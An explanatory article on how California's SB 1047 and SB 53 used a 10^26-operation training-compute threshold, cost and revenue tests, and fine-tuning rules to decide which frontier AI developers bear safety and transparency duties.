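# How California's SB 1047 and SB 53 defined frontier AI models by computing power

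## What is a compute threshold, and what did the two bills use it for?

California State Senator Scott Wiener has written two bills on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later, and SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Both bills put duties on companies that develop a small class of very large models, defined mainly as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Policy analysts call this a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal rule applies. Both bills also include a financial test. SB 1047's was based on the cost of training, while SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue.

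### Operations, and how to estimate them

An operation is one arithmetic step in a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. The usual abbreviation is FLOP, for floating-point operation. Floating-point is the format computers use to store most numbers that are not whole. Both bills count "integer or floating-point operations", according to their texts in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024; *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer's operations would therefore still count toward the threshold if the developer switched to whole-number arithmetic.

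The 10^26 figure is the total number of operations used in training. It is easy to mistake for a speed because "FLOPS", with a capital S, often means operations per second. SB 1047 also set a minimum speed, 10^20 operations per second, in its definition of a computing cluster. A cluster running constantly at that speed would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations.

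Developers do not tally operations one by one. For a dense model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the standard estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters, also called weights, are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or fragments of words in its training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. Producing a prediction takes roughly two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

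Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public records of AI training runs, lists the same figure. This is a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to cross the threshold with a model of the same size.

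Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters work on any given token. Only those active parameters go into the formula, as the technical report *Thomson* (2026) explains for its own models. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active at a time, and that it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula therefore gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Using all 671 billion parameters would give a result about eighteen times too high.

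A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, the peak speed of each chip, and the share of that peak they achieved. The last factor is the least certain. For the largest model in *Thomson*, using utilisation figures measured on a smaller model gave a total 2.2 times higher than assuming 30 percent would have. A difference of that size doesn't matter for a model hundreds of times below 10^26 operations, but it can matter for one close to it.

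Outsiders have a harder time estimating training compute because many companies don't publish a model's size or training data. In those cases, Epoch AI often estimates compute from the model's scores on standard tests. When it tried this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

### The stages of training

Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage. The model trains on a broad body of data, typically by learning to predict the next token, which produces weights with general abilities. Fine-tuning adjusts those weights by training on additional data, for instance to make the model follow instructions or handle legal documents. In reinforcement learning, a person or a program scores the model's outputs, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to raise the score. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by training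 V3 further this way. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, and can pass on much of the stronger model's ability using a small fraction of the original computation.

All of these stages use operations, and different companies may carry them out. That happens most easily with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A firm that fine-tunes such a model builds on computation that somebody else performed and paid for, so a law with a compute threshold has to specify whose operations count, and toward which model.

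### Why legislators chose compute

Legislators worry that a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. A law could refer to those abilities directly, but developers can't test for them until the model exists. Several of SB 1047's duties applied before training began, including having a written safety protocol and a means of shutting the model down. A compute threshold works at that stage because a company planning a training run knows roughly how large the model will be and how much data it will be trained on, and can estimate the compute from those.

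SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to take this consideration into account when it reviews the law's definitions each year. According to AGORA's text of the law, the factors it must weigh include how far a person can tell, before training or deploying a model, whether the law will apply, how simple that determination is, and whether anyone apart from the developer can verify it. Compute does well on timing and fairly well on simplicity. It does badly on outside verification at present, because Epoch AI's estimates have wide margins of error for companies that disclose little.

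The other reason to use compute is that it tends to rise with capability. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) calls training compute a useful proxy for what models can do because it is linked to test performance. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) similarly reasoned in its analysis of SB 53 that progress has come mostly from scaling up the resources used in training, so the most advanced models at any time are generally those trained with the most computation.

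That generalisation holds up, but it has well-known exceptions. The committee's examples of modern frontier models included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. Epoch AI estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 3.4 × 10^25 operations to train, and R1 was built on a far smaller pre-training run, so on these estimates neither is a "frontier model" under SB 53. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) notes that DeepSeek's latest models fell below the threshold, although US government testing had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricking a model past its safeguards) than comparable American models. It adds that better algorithms could make more dangerous abilities possible with less than 10^26 operations. In the findings that open SB 53, the Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies,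 or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

### Where 10^26 came from, and which models exceed it

The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order required developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce any model trained with more than that number of operations (Foley & Lardner, 2024). President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but SB 1047 had already adopted its figure, and SB 53 kept it. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold ten times lower, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

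A tenfold difference in the threshold decides whether the law covers dozens of models or almost none. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25. Only two of them, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), had estimates above 10^26. Epoch AI labelled the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative, and its likely range extended well below 10^26. Another eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no numerical estimate.

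No known model had reached the threshold when the Legislature was debating SB 1047. In July 2024, the law firm Foley & Lardner wrote that the bill covered no existing model, and another firm, Orrick (2024), wrote that no publicly disclosed model had passed the compute figure. Epoch AI had calculated that the top models would cross it during 2024 if compute kept growing fourfold a year. The first model in its records to do so was Grok-3, in February 2025. That October, shortly after Newsom signed SB 53, Singer and Phillips-Robins reported that outside analysts believed only a few models had crossed the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major companies to follow soon.

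The most detailed projection is Epoch AI's, published in May 2025. Epoch first estimated the size of the largest training run in each future year, based on hardware spending, how much computation a dollar buys, and how long the run lasts. It then assumed that other models would be spread out below the largest one roughly as they have been since 2010. The median projection is about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. These figures fall to about 10 and 61 if investment levels off, and rise to about 80 and 528 if it booms and spreads across more companies.

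These totals probably understate the number of models a regulator would face. Epoch AI counts only notable models, and it counts training runs rather than releases, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 count as one. A law that treated every further-trained version as a separate model would count more.

It is hard to tell from public information how well the projection is holding up. Epoch AI's 2026 summary of its findings gives no count of models, but it lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. That is barely more than Grok-3, even though the same summary says training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Undisclosed training runs may explain some of the gap, but some of it seems to be real. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how the big developers put much of their computation into experiments with training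 methods before starting long pre-training runs. It also notes that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5, despite pre-training on more data than any earlier model.

Even on the low projection, dozens of models would meet the threshold by 2030, up from none in 2024. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. SB 1047 would have let a state agency set a new compute figure by regulation from January 2027, but under SB 53 the California Department of Technology can only recommend a change, which the Legislature has to enact. The department stopped taking public input on the definitions at the start of June 2026, and its first report is due by January 1, 2027.

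### What became of the bills, and what they required

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 7, 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| August 28–29, 2024 | The Assembly and then the Senate pass SB 1047 |
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| January 7, 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 |
| July 9, 2025 | Wiener announces amendments that make SB 53 a transparency bill |
| September 29, 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
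| January 1, 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group of AI experts, which published its report in June 2025. Wiener drew on the group's recommendations for the provisions he added to SB 53 that July, according to *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. New York and Illinois have since adopted frontier AI laws that, like California's, are built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

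SB 1047 required the developer of a covered model to take reasonable care to keep it from causing mass casualties or comparable harm, and barred the developer from releasing it if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. Besides the safety protocol and the shutdown capability, AGORA's text of the bill required an independent audit every year from 2026, a yearly statement of compliance signed by a senior officer, and a report of any safety incident within 72 hours.

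SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model. It must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise its risk assessments, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Late amendments cut that maximum from $10 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The same amendments dropped a requirement for independent audits, and SB 53 does not ban the release of models that are too dangerous.

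## Why did both bills add a money test to the compute threshold?

Lawmakers added money tests mainly to reassure smaller companies. A threshold of 10^26 operations already left out nearly everyone, but critics kept arguing that SB 1047 would burden start-ups, and a dollar figure answers that charge more directly than a number of operations does. Amendments reshaped the main test in both bills:

| Text | What brought the main duties |
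|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 20, 2024 | A model above 10^26 operations, or one with similar performance |
| SB 1047, June 5, 2024 onward | A model above 10^26 operations, with computing worth over $100 million |
| SB 53, July 8, 2025 | Training a model above 10^26 operations |
| SB 53, committee amendments of July 2025 | The same, plus company revenue over $100 million |
| SB 53, September 5, 2025, and the final law | The same, plus revenue over $500 million including affiliates (lighter duties below that) |

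### From "or" to "and"

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) analyzed the bill's March 20 text, which covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or if one could reasonably expect it to do about as well as such a model on common benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do. The performance test was meant to catch efficient models, so the bill would still have applied if a company had matched a 10^26 model with a tenth of the computation.

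The clause originally compared a model with what 10^26 operations could produce "in 2024". According to a footnote in the Senate analysis, those two words were a drafting leftover that Wiener had agreed to remove. They were apparently still there in June, according to *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post on that month's amendments. With the year included, the standard stays fixed while training methods improve, so developers need less computation each year to reach it and the bill covers more models. Without the year, a model has to match whatever 10^26 operations can produce at the time to be covered.

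The June 5 amendments replaced the performance clause with a cost condition. A model now had to be trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that computing power had to be worth more than $100 million. The final text, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), valued the operations at average cloud-computing prices at the start of training, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". The June 5 wording was "at the time of training". Because a large run can last months, fixing the date at the start let a developer work out before training whether a model would meet the cost condition. From January 2026, the $100 million would have risen each year with California's consumer prices.

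Developers had to use the market price of computing power, even if they owned their chips or rented them at a discount. Salaries and data did not count.

With "or", the bill could cover a model that used fewer than 10^26 operations, while "and" meant that a model could exceed that number and still not be covered.

### How falling prices raise the threshold

Suppose that a chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, which is roughly what an Nvidia H100 manages at 40 percent of its peak speed. The time needed for 10^26 operations is then

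10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

At $2 per chip-hour, the computing costs $139 million and the bill covers the model. At $1, it costs $69 million, and the same model escapes. The crossover comes at $1.44. Below that price the 10^26 figure no longer has any effect, and the real limit is the amount of computation that $100 million will buy:

effective threshold = ($100 million ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × (4 × 10^14).

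At $1 an hour, the calculation gives 1.44 × 10^26 operations, and at 50 cents it gives 2.88 × 10^26. Faster chips have the same effect as cheaper ones, since a chip that does twice as much work for $2 an hour costs the same per operation as the original chip at $1. The inflation adjustment also raises the threshold, because it increases the dollar figure while the price of computing falls.

Mowshowitz raised this objection. "Effectively, the 10^26 requirement is dead," he wrote, expecting the price of that much computing to drop below $100 million before the end of 2024. He cited rough estimates by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had put it at $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100s, an older Nvidia chip. The bill would cover the training run only at the higher price, and it did not specify which chip's price to use, so a developer near the line would have had some room to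 choose. The bill had previously been set to get stricter over time, but the money test would make it get weaker as computing prices fell. Mowshowitz also pointed out that algorithms keep improving, so the models below the line would become more capable even if prices stood still.

He conceded that the practical effect might be small. The biggest developers would soon be spending far more than $100 million on a run, so a model just under the limit would already be behind the frontier. Its developer could also have claimed the bill's "limited duty exemption" by certifying that the model had no hazardous capabilities and would not come close to having any, so escaping the definition would save only some paperwork. That stopped being true later that June, when the Assembly's privacy committee removed the exemption. After that, a developer whose model fell below the cost limit avoided all of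 the duties that came with a covered model.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection saw the cost floor as a strength. Its analysis for a June 18 hearing, *SB 1047* (2024), said there had been much misconception about the bill and stressed that the requirements reached only models costing over $100 million in computing power to train, and that only the Legislature could change that figure. This is a good answer to the critics the committee had in mind, who worried about start-ups, because no agency could later lower the floor to reach such companies. It does not address Mowshowitz's complaint that the floor would let too much through. The committee was aware of that problem and noted that the Legislature might have to step in if the cost of a 10^26 model fell below $100 million and such models proved able to cause critical harm.

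The floor also undercut another of the committee's amendments, which would have let a state agency change the compute figure from 2027. The committee was not sure that 10^26 was right. Models trained with 10^25 operations, the European Union's figure, might one day be dangerous, or models trained with 10^26 might turn out to be harmless. But a 10^25 model costs only about $14 million to train at $2 per chip-hour, so the bill would have left it out whatever compute figure the agency chose. At that price, the agency could have lowered the effective threshold only to about 7 × 10^25, and at $1 per chip-hour it could not have lowered it at all.

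### What industry and the sponsors said about SB 1047's test

The bill's supporters treated the compute and cost thresholds as covering the same models. Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, wrote to the committee that models above 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million to develop and did not yet publicly exist. A coalition of labs, start-ups and other groups described the covered models in much the same way. Another co-sponsor, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, said the bill would help academics and start-ups compete on more equal terms. If every model above the compute threshold had cost at least $100 million, the cost test would have made no difference. Clark's lower estimate suggests that a model could already cross the compute threshold for less than that.

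The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) wrote on behalf of a coalition of trade associations that it still worried about the bill's effect on start-ups, and that the bill should have regulated high-risk uses instead of the technology itself. It also argued that developers would be liable for uses of their models that they could not control, which would make it harder for them to release models openly. A cost floor only partly addresses the worry about start-ups, because a start-up that depends on open models could suffer if fewer were released, even if it never trained a covered model of its own.

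Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, thought the bill favoured the largest incumbents. It expected the special treatment of their models, and of derivatives built on them, to reduce the number of independent newcomers. This complaint is narrower than the association implied in its letter, because after June 5 the problem could directly affect only a newcomer able to spend $100 million on computing for one model.

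TechNet, another industry group, also registered opposition. Two venture funds, Lionheart Ventures and Mythos Ventures, registered support, but the committee's analysis doesn't quote any investor or leading AI company on the cost test.

### The veto and the working group's advice

Newsom's veto message criticised sorting models by size and expense. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, more specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

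Newsom's first complaint applies to the compute threshold and even more to the cost test, which would have exempted a cheap model regardless of what it could do. His veto message is less clear about the remedy. If small models can be dangerous, the obvious response is a law that covers more of them, but Newsom also worried about holding back innovation. A test based on a model's capabilities might satisfy both concerns, but then developers couldn't know before training whether the law applied to them.

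The working group that Newsom set up after the veto tried to deal with this. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. Their June 2025 report, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes at length, concluded that compute thresholds, if lawmakers use them at all, may work best as "an initial filter". Compute would be an easy way to pick out developers that might deserve a closer look, and regulators would then use other evidence to decide how to treat them. The group pointed to the European Union's AI Act, under which 10^25 operations is the default threshold but the regulator can also consider factors such as benchmark results, dataset size and number of users.

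The working group gave little support to either kind of money test. It thought training compute might still be the best measure of the resources used to train a model, because monetary cost and dataset size are hard to compare across developers. That counts against SB 1047's $100 million test. The group also called thresholds based on company size "generally undesirable", because small companies can build influential and risky models, as DeepSeek had shown, and because such thresholds could cover huge firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

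### SB 53 moves the test to the company

The July 8, 2025 text of SB 53 defined a "large developer" by compute alone, with no revenue test yet. The term covered anyone who had trained, or started to train, a foundation model (a general-purpose model built on broad data) with more than 10^26 operations. Wiener told the committee that such companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. The Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor, and several other groups wrote in a letter that the bill would place no burden on smaller companies. They evidently thought that the compute threshold alone was enough to protect those companies.

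For its July 16 hearing, the committee proposed adding a requirement that the developer had more than $100 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, and Wiener accepted it. Anthropic had included the same figure in its proposal for transparency rules about a week earlier. The amendments also removed a finding that 10^26 operations captured "only highly resourced developers", which makes sense, since a revenue test would have been pointless if the finding were true.

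The committee's July analysis gives two reasons for adding a revenue test. The first, that it would spare smaller start-ups, is plainly true. The second, that it responds to the working group's warning about relying on compute alone, is much less convincing. The group had suggested a closer look at whatever passed the compute filter. A revenue test involves no closer look at the model. It exempts some developers because they earn little, whether or not their models are safe.

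The September 5 amendments raised the figure to $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a second analysis written for a September 11 hearing, attributes this and several other changes to the opposition's concerns. The amendments also counted affiliates' revenue, so that a large group could not avoid the test by training its models in a subsidiary with few sales. In the July version, a company below the revenue line had no duties as a developer, even if it had trained a model above 10^26 operations. The September text made such a company a "frontier developer" with a short list of duties, while companies above the line became "large frontier developers" with the full list. The changes therefore reduced the duties of a developer with $300 million in revenue and added duties for one with $50 million.

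### What smaller frontier developers still have to do

The report that every frontier developer must publish with a new model is due for substantially modified versions too. If the developer's revenue is $500 million or less, the contents are basic:

- the developer's website and a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports and the kinds of output it can produce
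- its intended uses, and any general restrictions on them

Smaller frontier developers must also meet the deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. They also may not retaliate against employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents and report a serious danger or a violation of the law.

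Smaller frontier developers don't have to produce the framework and risk summaries required of large ones, or provide an anonymous reporting channel for staff. According to the committee's September analysis, the civil penalties for failing to publish a document or report an incident apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that didn't report an incident would be breaking the law, but it would not face that fine.

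### Reactions to the revenue test

Anthropic supported SB 53, including its money test. It wrote in its letter that the bill was right to focus on large companies building the most powerful systems, and that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models and should not face unnecessary burdens. The claim about which companies will develop powerful models is a prediction, and DeepSeek is the usual counterexample.

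In July, before the revenue test appeared, CalChamber argued that the bill should consider a model's risk rather than its developer's size. It called the number of operations a flawed proxy for catastrophic risk that could soon be out of date, and warned against going back to SB 1047's cost test. It suggested that the bill could instead anticipate national or international benchmarks of what models can do. In September CalChamber repeated the argument with TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, this time quoting the working group's warning about company-level thresholds. The business groups had worried about start-ups in 2024 and were complaining a year later that the law let small developers off, but they said they had always held that size is a poor guide to risk. In the September letter, they described the bill as applying only to companies with at least $500 million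 in revenue, overlooking the duties that the new text gave to every frontier developer.

In July, Chamber of Progress objected to a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold", arguing that it could miss risky small models and ignored the changing price of computing. The July 8 text had no such threshold. The point about prices is a fair criticism of SB 1047. Mowshowitz had made a similar one, although he wanted a stricter bill and Chamber of Progress wanted no bill.

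Cheaper computing would have taken models out of SB 1047, a problem that SB 53's revenue test avoids. SB 53's compute threshold stays at 10^26 operations as computing gets cheaper, so more companies can afford to reach it and come under the law, at least in its lower tier.

The compute threshold also resolves one of the working group's two concerns about company size, because a retailer or bank that is only experimenting with AI will not have trained a model above 10^26 operations. The other concern, about small companies with powerful models, remains. An AI start-up can raise billions of dollars from investors before it has much revenue, so it could train one of the largest models in the world and still have only the lighter duties until the calendar year after its revenue passed $500 million.

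## Who was responsible for a fine-tuned model under SB 1047?

SB 1047's compute and cost tests are simplest to apply when one company does all of a model's training. But one company might train a model using more than 10^26 operations and publish the weights, and a second might download them and train the model further on chemistry papers. If somebody then used the result to make a weapon, the first company would have done nearly all of the training, but the second may have done the training that made the weapon possible.

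The bill's final text divided modified models into two groups. Copies and lightly modified versions were "covered model derivatives", and the company that trained the original stayed responsible for them. It had to consider what derivatives might do when it tested the original, took reasonable care against mass harm and decided whether a release was too risky. A firm that did enough fine-tuning created a new covered model and took on a developer's duties itself. A firm that did less had no duties under the bill, although ordinary negligence law still applied to it.

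Amendments changed the meaning of "enough" three times:

| Version of SB 1047 | When the original developer's responsibility ended |
|---|---|
| April 8, 2024 | Never, unless the new model was trained independently |
| June 5 | Fine-tuning above 25 percent of the original compute |
| June 20 (probably) and July 3 | Fine-tuning of at least 3 × 10^25 operations |
| August 19 (probably), August 22 and final | The same, with computing worth over $10 million |

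### From no limit to 25 percent

The April 8 text of SB 1047 defined a "derivative model" as any copy of a model, modified or not, or any combination of a model with other software. It excluded only models trained entirely independently. A firm could therefore have trained an open-weight model further with ten times the original compute, and the original developer would still have been responsible for the outcome. The text required that developer to have safeguards against people using or creating derivatives to cause critical harm. A model counted as having a dangerous ability even if the ability appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out.

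Transformer's *Wiener* reports that, at a town hall shortly before the June amendments, Wiener promised to narrow the bill so that developers would not be liable for a model that someone else had significantly fine-tuned. The California Legislature's June 5 text set the threshold for significant fine-tuning at 25 percent of the operations used to train the original model. Above that, the fine-tuned model no longer counted as a derivative.

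Mowshowitz, who had suggested much the same rule, thought it solved the biggest problem in the earlier draft, which could have made open-weight developers liable for unrelated models that others trained on top of theirs. He reasoned that if a model received less extra training than the threshold, its original developer had still done most of the work and should bear the consequences. He also wanted the bill to make clear that fine-tuning included further pre-training on somebody else's weights. The final definition, adjusting a trained model's weights "by exposing it to additional data", seems broad enough to include this. It is less clear whether the definition covers reinforcement learning, where the model may learn mostly from scores on its own outputs.

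To apply the 25 percent rule, a fine-tuner had to know the original model's training compute, which many companies keep secret. The June 5 text therefore required developers who made fine-tuning possible to give fine-tuners enough information to tell whether they had passed the 25 percent threshold.

SB 1047 also left a possible gap. Heavy fine-tuning ended the original developer's responsibility, but the firm that did the fine-tuning became responsible only if its model was itself a covered model, which required more than 10^26 operations. The bill did not specify whether the original training counted toward that total. If it didn't, a firm could have added 5 × 10^25 operations to a 10^26 model, and neither developer would have been responsible for the result.

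The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found another loophole. The June 5 text exempted derivatives from most of its requirements and counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, no matter who had made it. A developer could have copied its own model onto different hardware and claimed the exemption.

### A fixed number of operations

The committee's amendments, written for its June 18 hearing, closed both gaps. They made developers responsible for both covered models and derivatives, and they also counted a model as covered if it was made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists a new version of the bill two days after the hearing, and Foley & Lardner described the fixed figure as part of the July 3 version.

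For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the change made little difference. Responsibility would have shifted at 2.5 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning under the old 25 percent rule and at 3 × 10^25, or 30 percent of the original compute, under the new fixed rule. The two thresholds are equal for a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and the fixed one is lower for anything larger. For a 10^27 model, the old rule would have required 2.5 × 10^26 operations of fine-tuning, while the new one would still have required 3 × 10^25, which is 3 percent of the original compute, or 0.3 percent for a 10^28 model.

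The fixed rule is easier to apply, since a fine-tuner counts only its own operations, and the committee dropped the duty to share information about the original run. But it doesn't fit Mowshowitz's reasoning. A company that trained a model with 10^27 operations would hand over responsibility to a fine-tuner that used 3 × 10^25, even though the first company did about 97 percent of the combined training. This is reasonable if the main worry is what the model learns from the extra training, because 3 × 10^25 operations on virology data could be dangerous however large the original run was, but it is harder to defend if the danger comes mostly from the general ability the first company built.

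Either way, the threshold was far above what most people mean by fine-tuning. It was 3 × 10^25 operations, roughly four-fifths of the compute used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. At $2 per chip-hour, on the assumptions used earlier for the $100 million test, that much compute would cost about $42 million. Start-ups and university labs would almost never have reached the threshold, so the original developer would have kept responsibility for nearly every fine-tuned version of its model.

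### The $10 million condition

Under the last change, made in August, anyone who used less than $10 million worth of computing to fine-tune a covered model would not be a developer and would have no obligations. Calvin explained the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The change probably entered the bill with the August 19 version, and it appears in the California Legislature's August 22 text.

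At 2024 prices, the $10 million condition excluded no one who met the existing threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, because that much computing already cost about four times as much. Like the $100 million floor, the condition limited how far a state agency could lower the compute threshold from 2027. At $2 per chip-hour, $10 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, so the agency could not have placed duties on anyone who fine-tuned with less. The condition would have excluded developers who met the original threshold only if the price fell below about 48 cents per chip-hour.

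Calvin described a related clarification for open models, which may already have been fine-tuned by an unknown amount before someone downloads them. A person would have obligations only after doing the entire threshold amount of fine-tuning themselves. Calvin expected common-law standards to stop companies from splitting a run on purpose, and the bill's definition of a "person" also helped, because it included a "group of persons acting in concert". The case is harder for firms with no connection to each other. If three such firms each added 2 × 10^25 operations in turn, the model would have had 6 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning, arguably too much for a derivative of the original, but none of the firms would have been its developer.

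### Four fine-tunes under the final text

The August amendment also created a gap that its sponsors don't seem to have intended. In the California Legislature's final text, fine-tuning a covered model produced a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and the computing cost more than $10 million. It produced a derivative if it used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and the computing cost more than $10 million. Because both definitions included the cost condition, a model fine-tuned with $10 million or less of computing met neither.

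The sponsors' guide to the bill, the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, is much simpler. It describes a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model, with no minimum cost. Four examples show the difference:

| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning clauses, read literally | Sponsors' summary |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 operations, $50 million | New covered model | New covered model |
| 2 × 10^25 operations, $20 million | Derivative | Derivative |
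| 10^23 operations, $100,000 | Neither | Derivative |
| 4 × 10^25 operations, $9 million | Neither | Derivative |

The $100,000 model cost too little to be either a new covered model or a derivative. The $9 million model cost too little to be a new covered model and used too much computing power to be a derivative. The $9 million case would have been rare, since it requires computing power at about 32 cents per chip-hour, but the $100,000 case is typical of how companies and researchers use open weights.

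Another clause might have covered both models. The definition of a derivative also included "a copy of a covered model that has been combined with other software", with no limit on compute or cost. Nearly every model in use runs inside other software, such as a chat interface, so the clause could cover most fine-tuned models once somebody started using them. It would not obviously cover fine-tuned weights that someone had only posted for download.

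A decent argument supports reading the clause that broadly. The bill already counted copies with "post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning" as derivatives, and its list of such modifications included combining a model with other software. The separate software clause therefore adds nothing unless it also applies to fine-tuned copies. But the broad reading goes too far, because it would also apply to the $50 million model as soon as its maker built a chatbot around it. The model would then be both a new covered model and a derivative of the old one, and the original developer would still be responsible for it. A court could avoid that result by deciding that such a heavily retrained model was no longer a "copy", but the bill gave no test for this.

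The most likely explanation is a drafting mistake. In the July 3 version, fine-tuning below the compute limit always produced a derivative. Whoever added the $10 million condition in August seems to have put the same words into the definitions of both a covered model and a derivative. In the first definition, they protect small fine-tuners, as the sponsors wanted, but in the second they remove the cheapest modified models from the original developer's responsibility. Deleting the words from the second definition would have fixed the $100,000 case, but the $9 million case would have needed a broader rule that every fine-tuned copy is a derivative unless it is a new covered model.

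Lawyers read the clause in several ways. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) repeated it literally, including the minimum cost. Pillsbury, another law firm, listed any fine-tuned covered model as a derivative, much as the sponsors did. The legal blog Inside Global Tech wrote that a fine-tuned derivative needed at least 3 × 10^25 operations, though the clause set that figure as a maximum. In the trade press, Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported that models fine-tuned for less than $10 million were exempt. The sponsors had instead described an exemption for the people doing the fine-tuning, which could leave the original developer responsible for the model.

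The gap might not have helped an original developer much. The bill still required the developer's safety protocol to describe how its tests assessed the risks of post-training modifications, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning of any size. The bill's definition of critical harm also included harm that the original model "materially enabled". If someone spent $100,000 turning a covered model into one that gave advice on weapons, the original developer could argue that the result was not a derivative, but would still have to explain why its own model had not materially enabled any resulting harm.

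### Could a developer answer for other people's training?

Under the bill's fixed rule, the original developer of a 10^26 model remained responsible for its safety after additional training that used up to nearly a third of the original compute. The Assembly committee wrote of this requirement, "It is not clear that this is possible."

It supported this by comparing the data used for fine-tuning with the data used to train GPT-4. According to leaked specifications, which the committee warned might not be entirely reliable, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI's guidance indicated that a model's behavior starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. At about 2,048 tokens each, 100 examples come to roughly 200,000 tokens, or one for every 65 million in the original training. Thirty percent of GPT-4's training data would be nearly 4 trillion tokens. A developer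 would therefore be responsible for models fine-tuned on up to about 20 million times as much data as it takes to start changing their behavior.

The comparison is good evidence that a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model. It is weaker evidence that so little can make a model dangerous, because teaching a model to answer in a certain style takes much less fine-tuning than teaching it to design a pathogen. The figures also don't show where the threshold for shifting responsibility should have been. If a few hundred thousand tokens could make a safe model dangerous, lowering the threshold to that level would have put developers' duties on thousands of small firms and researchers. The committee kept the threshold at 3 × 10^25 operations and left the state to revise it as evidence accumulated.

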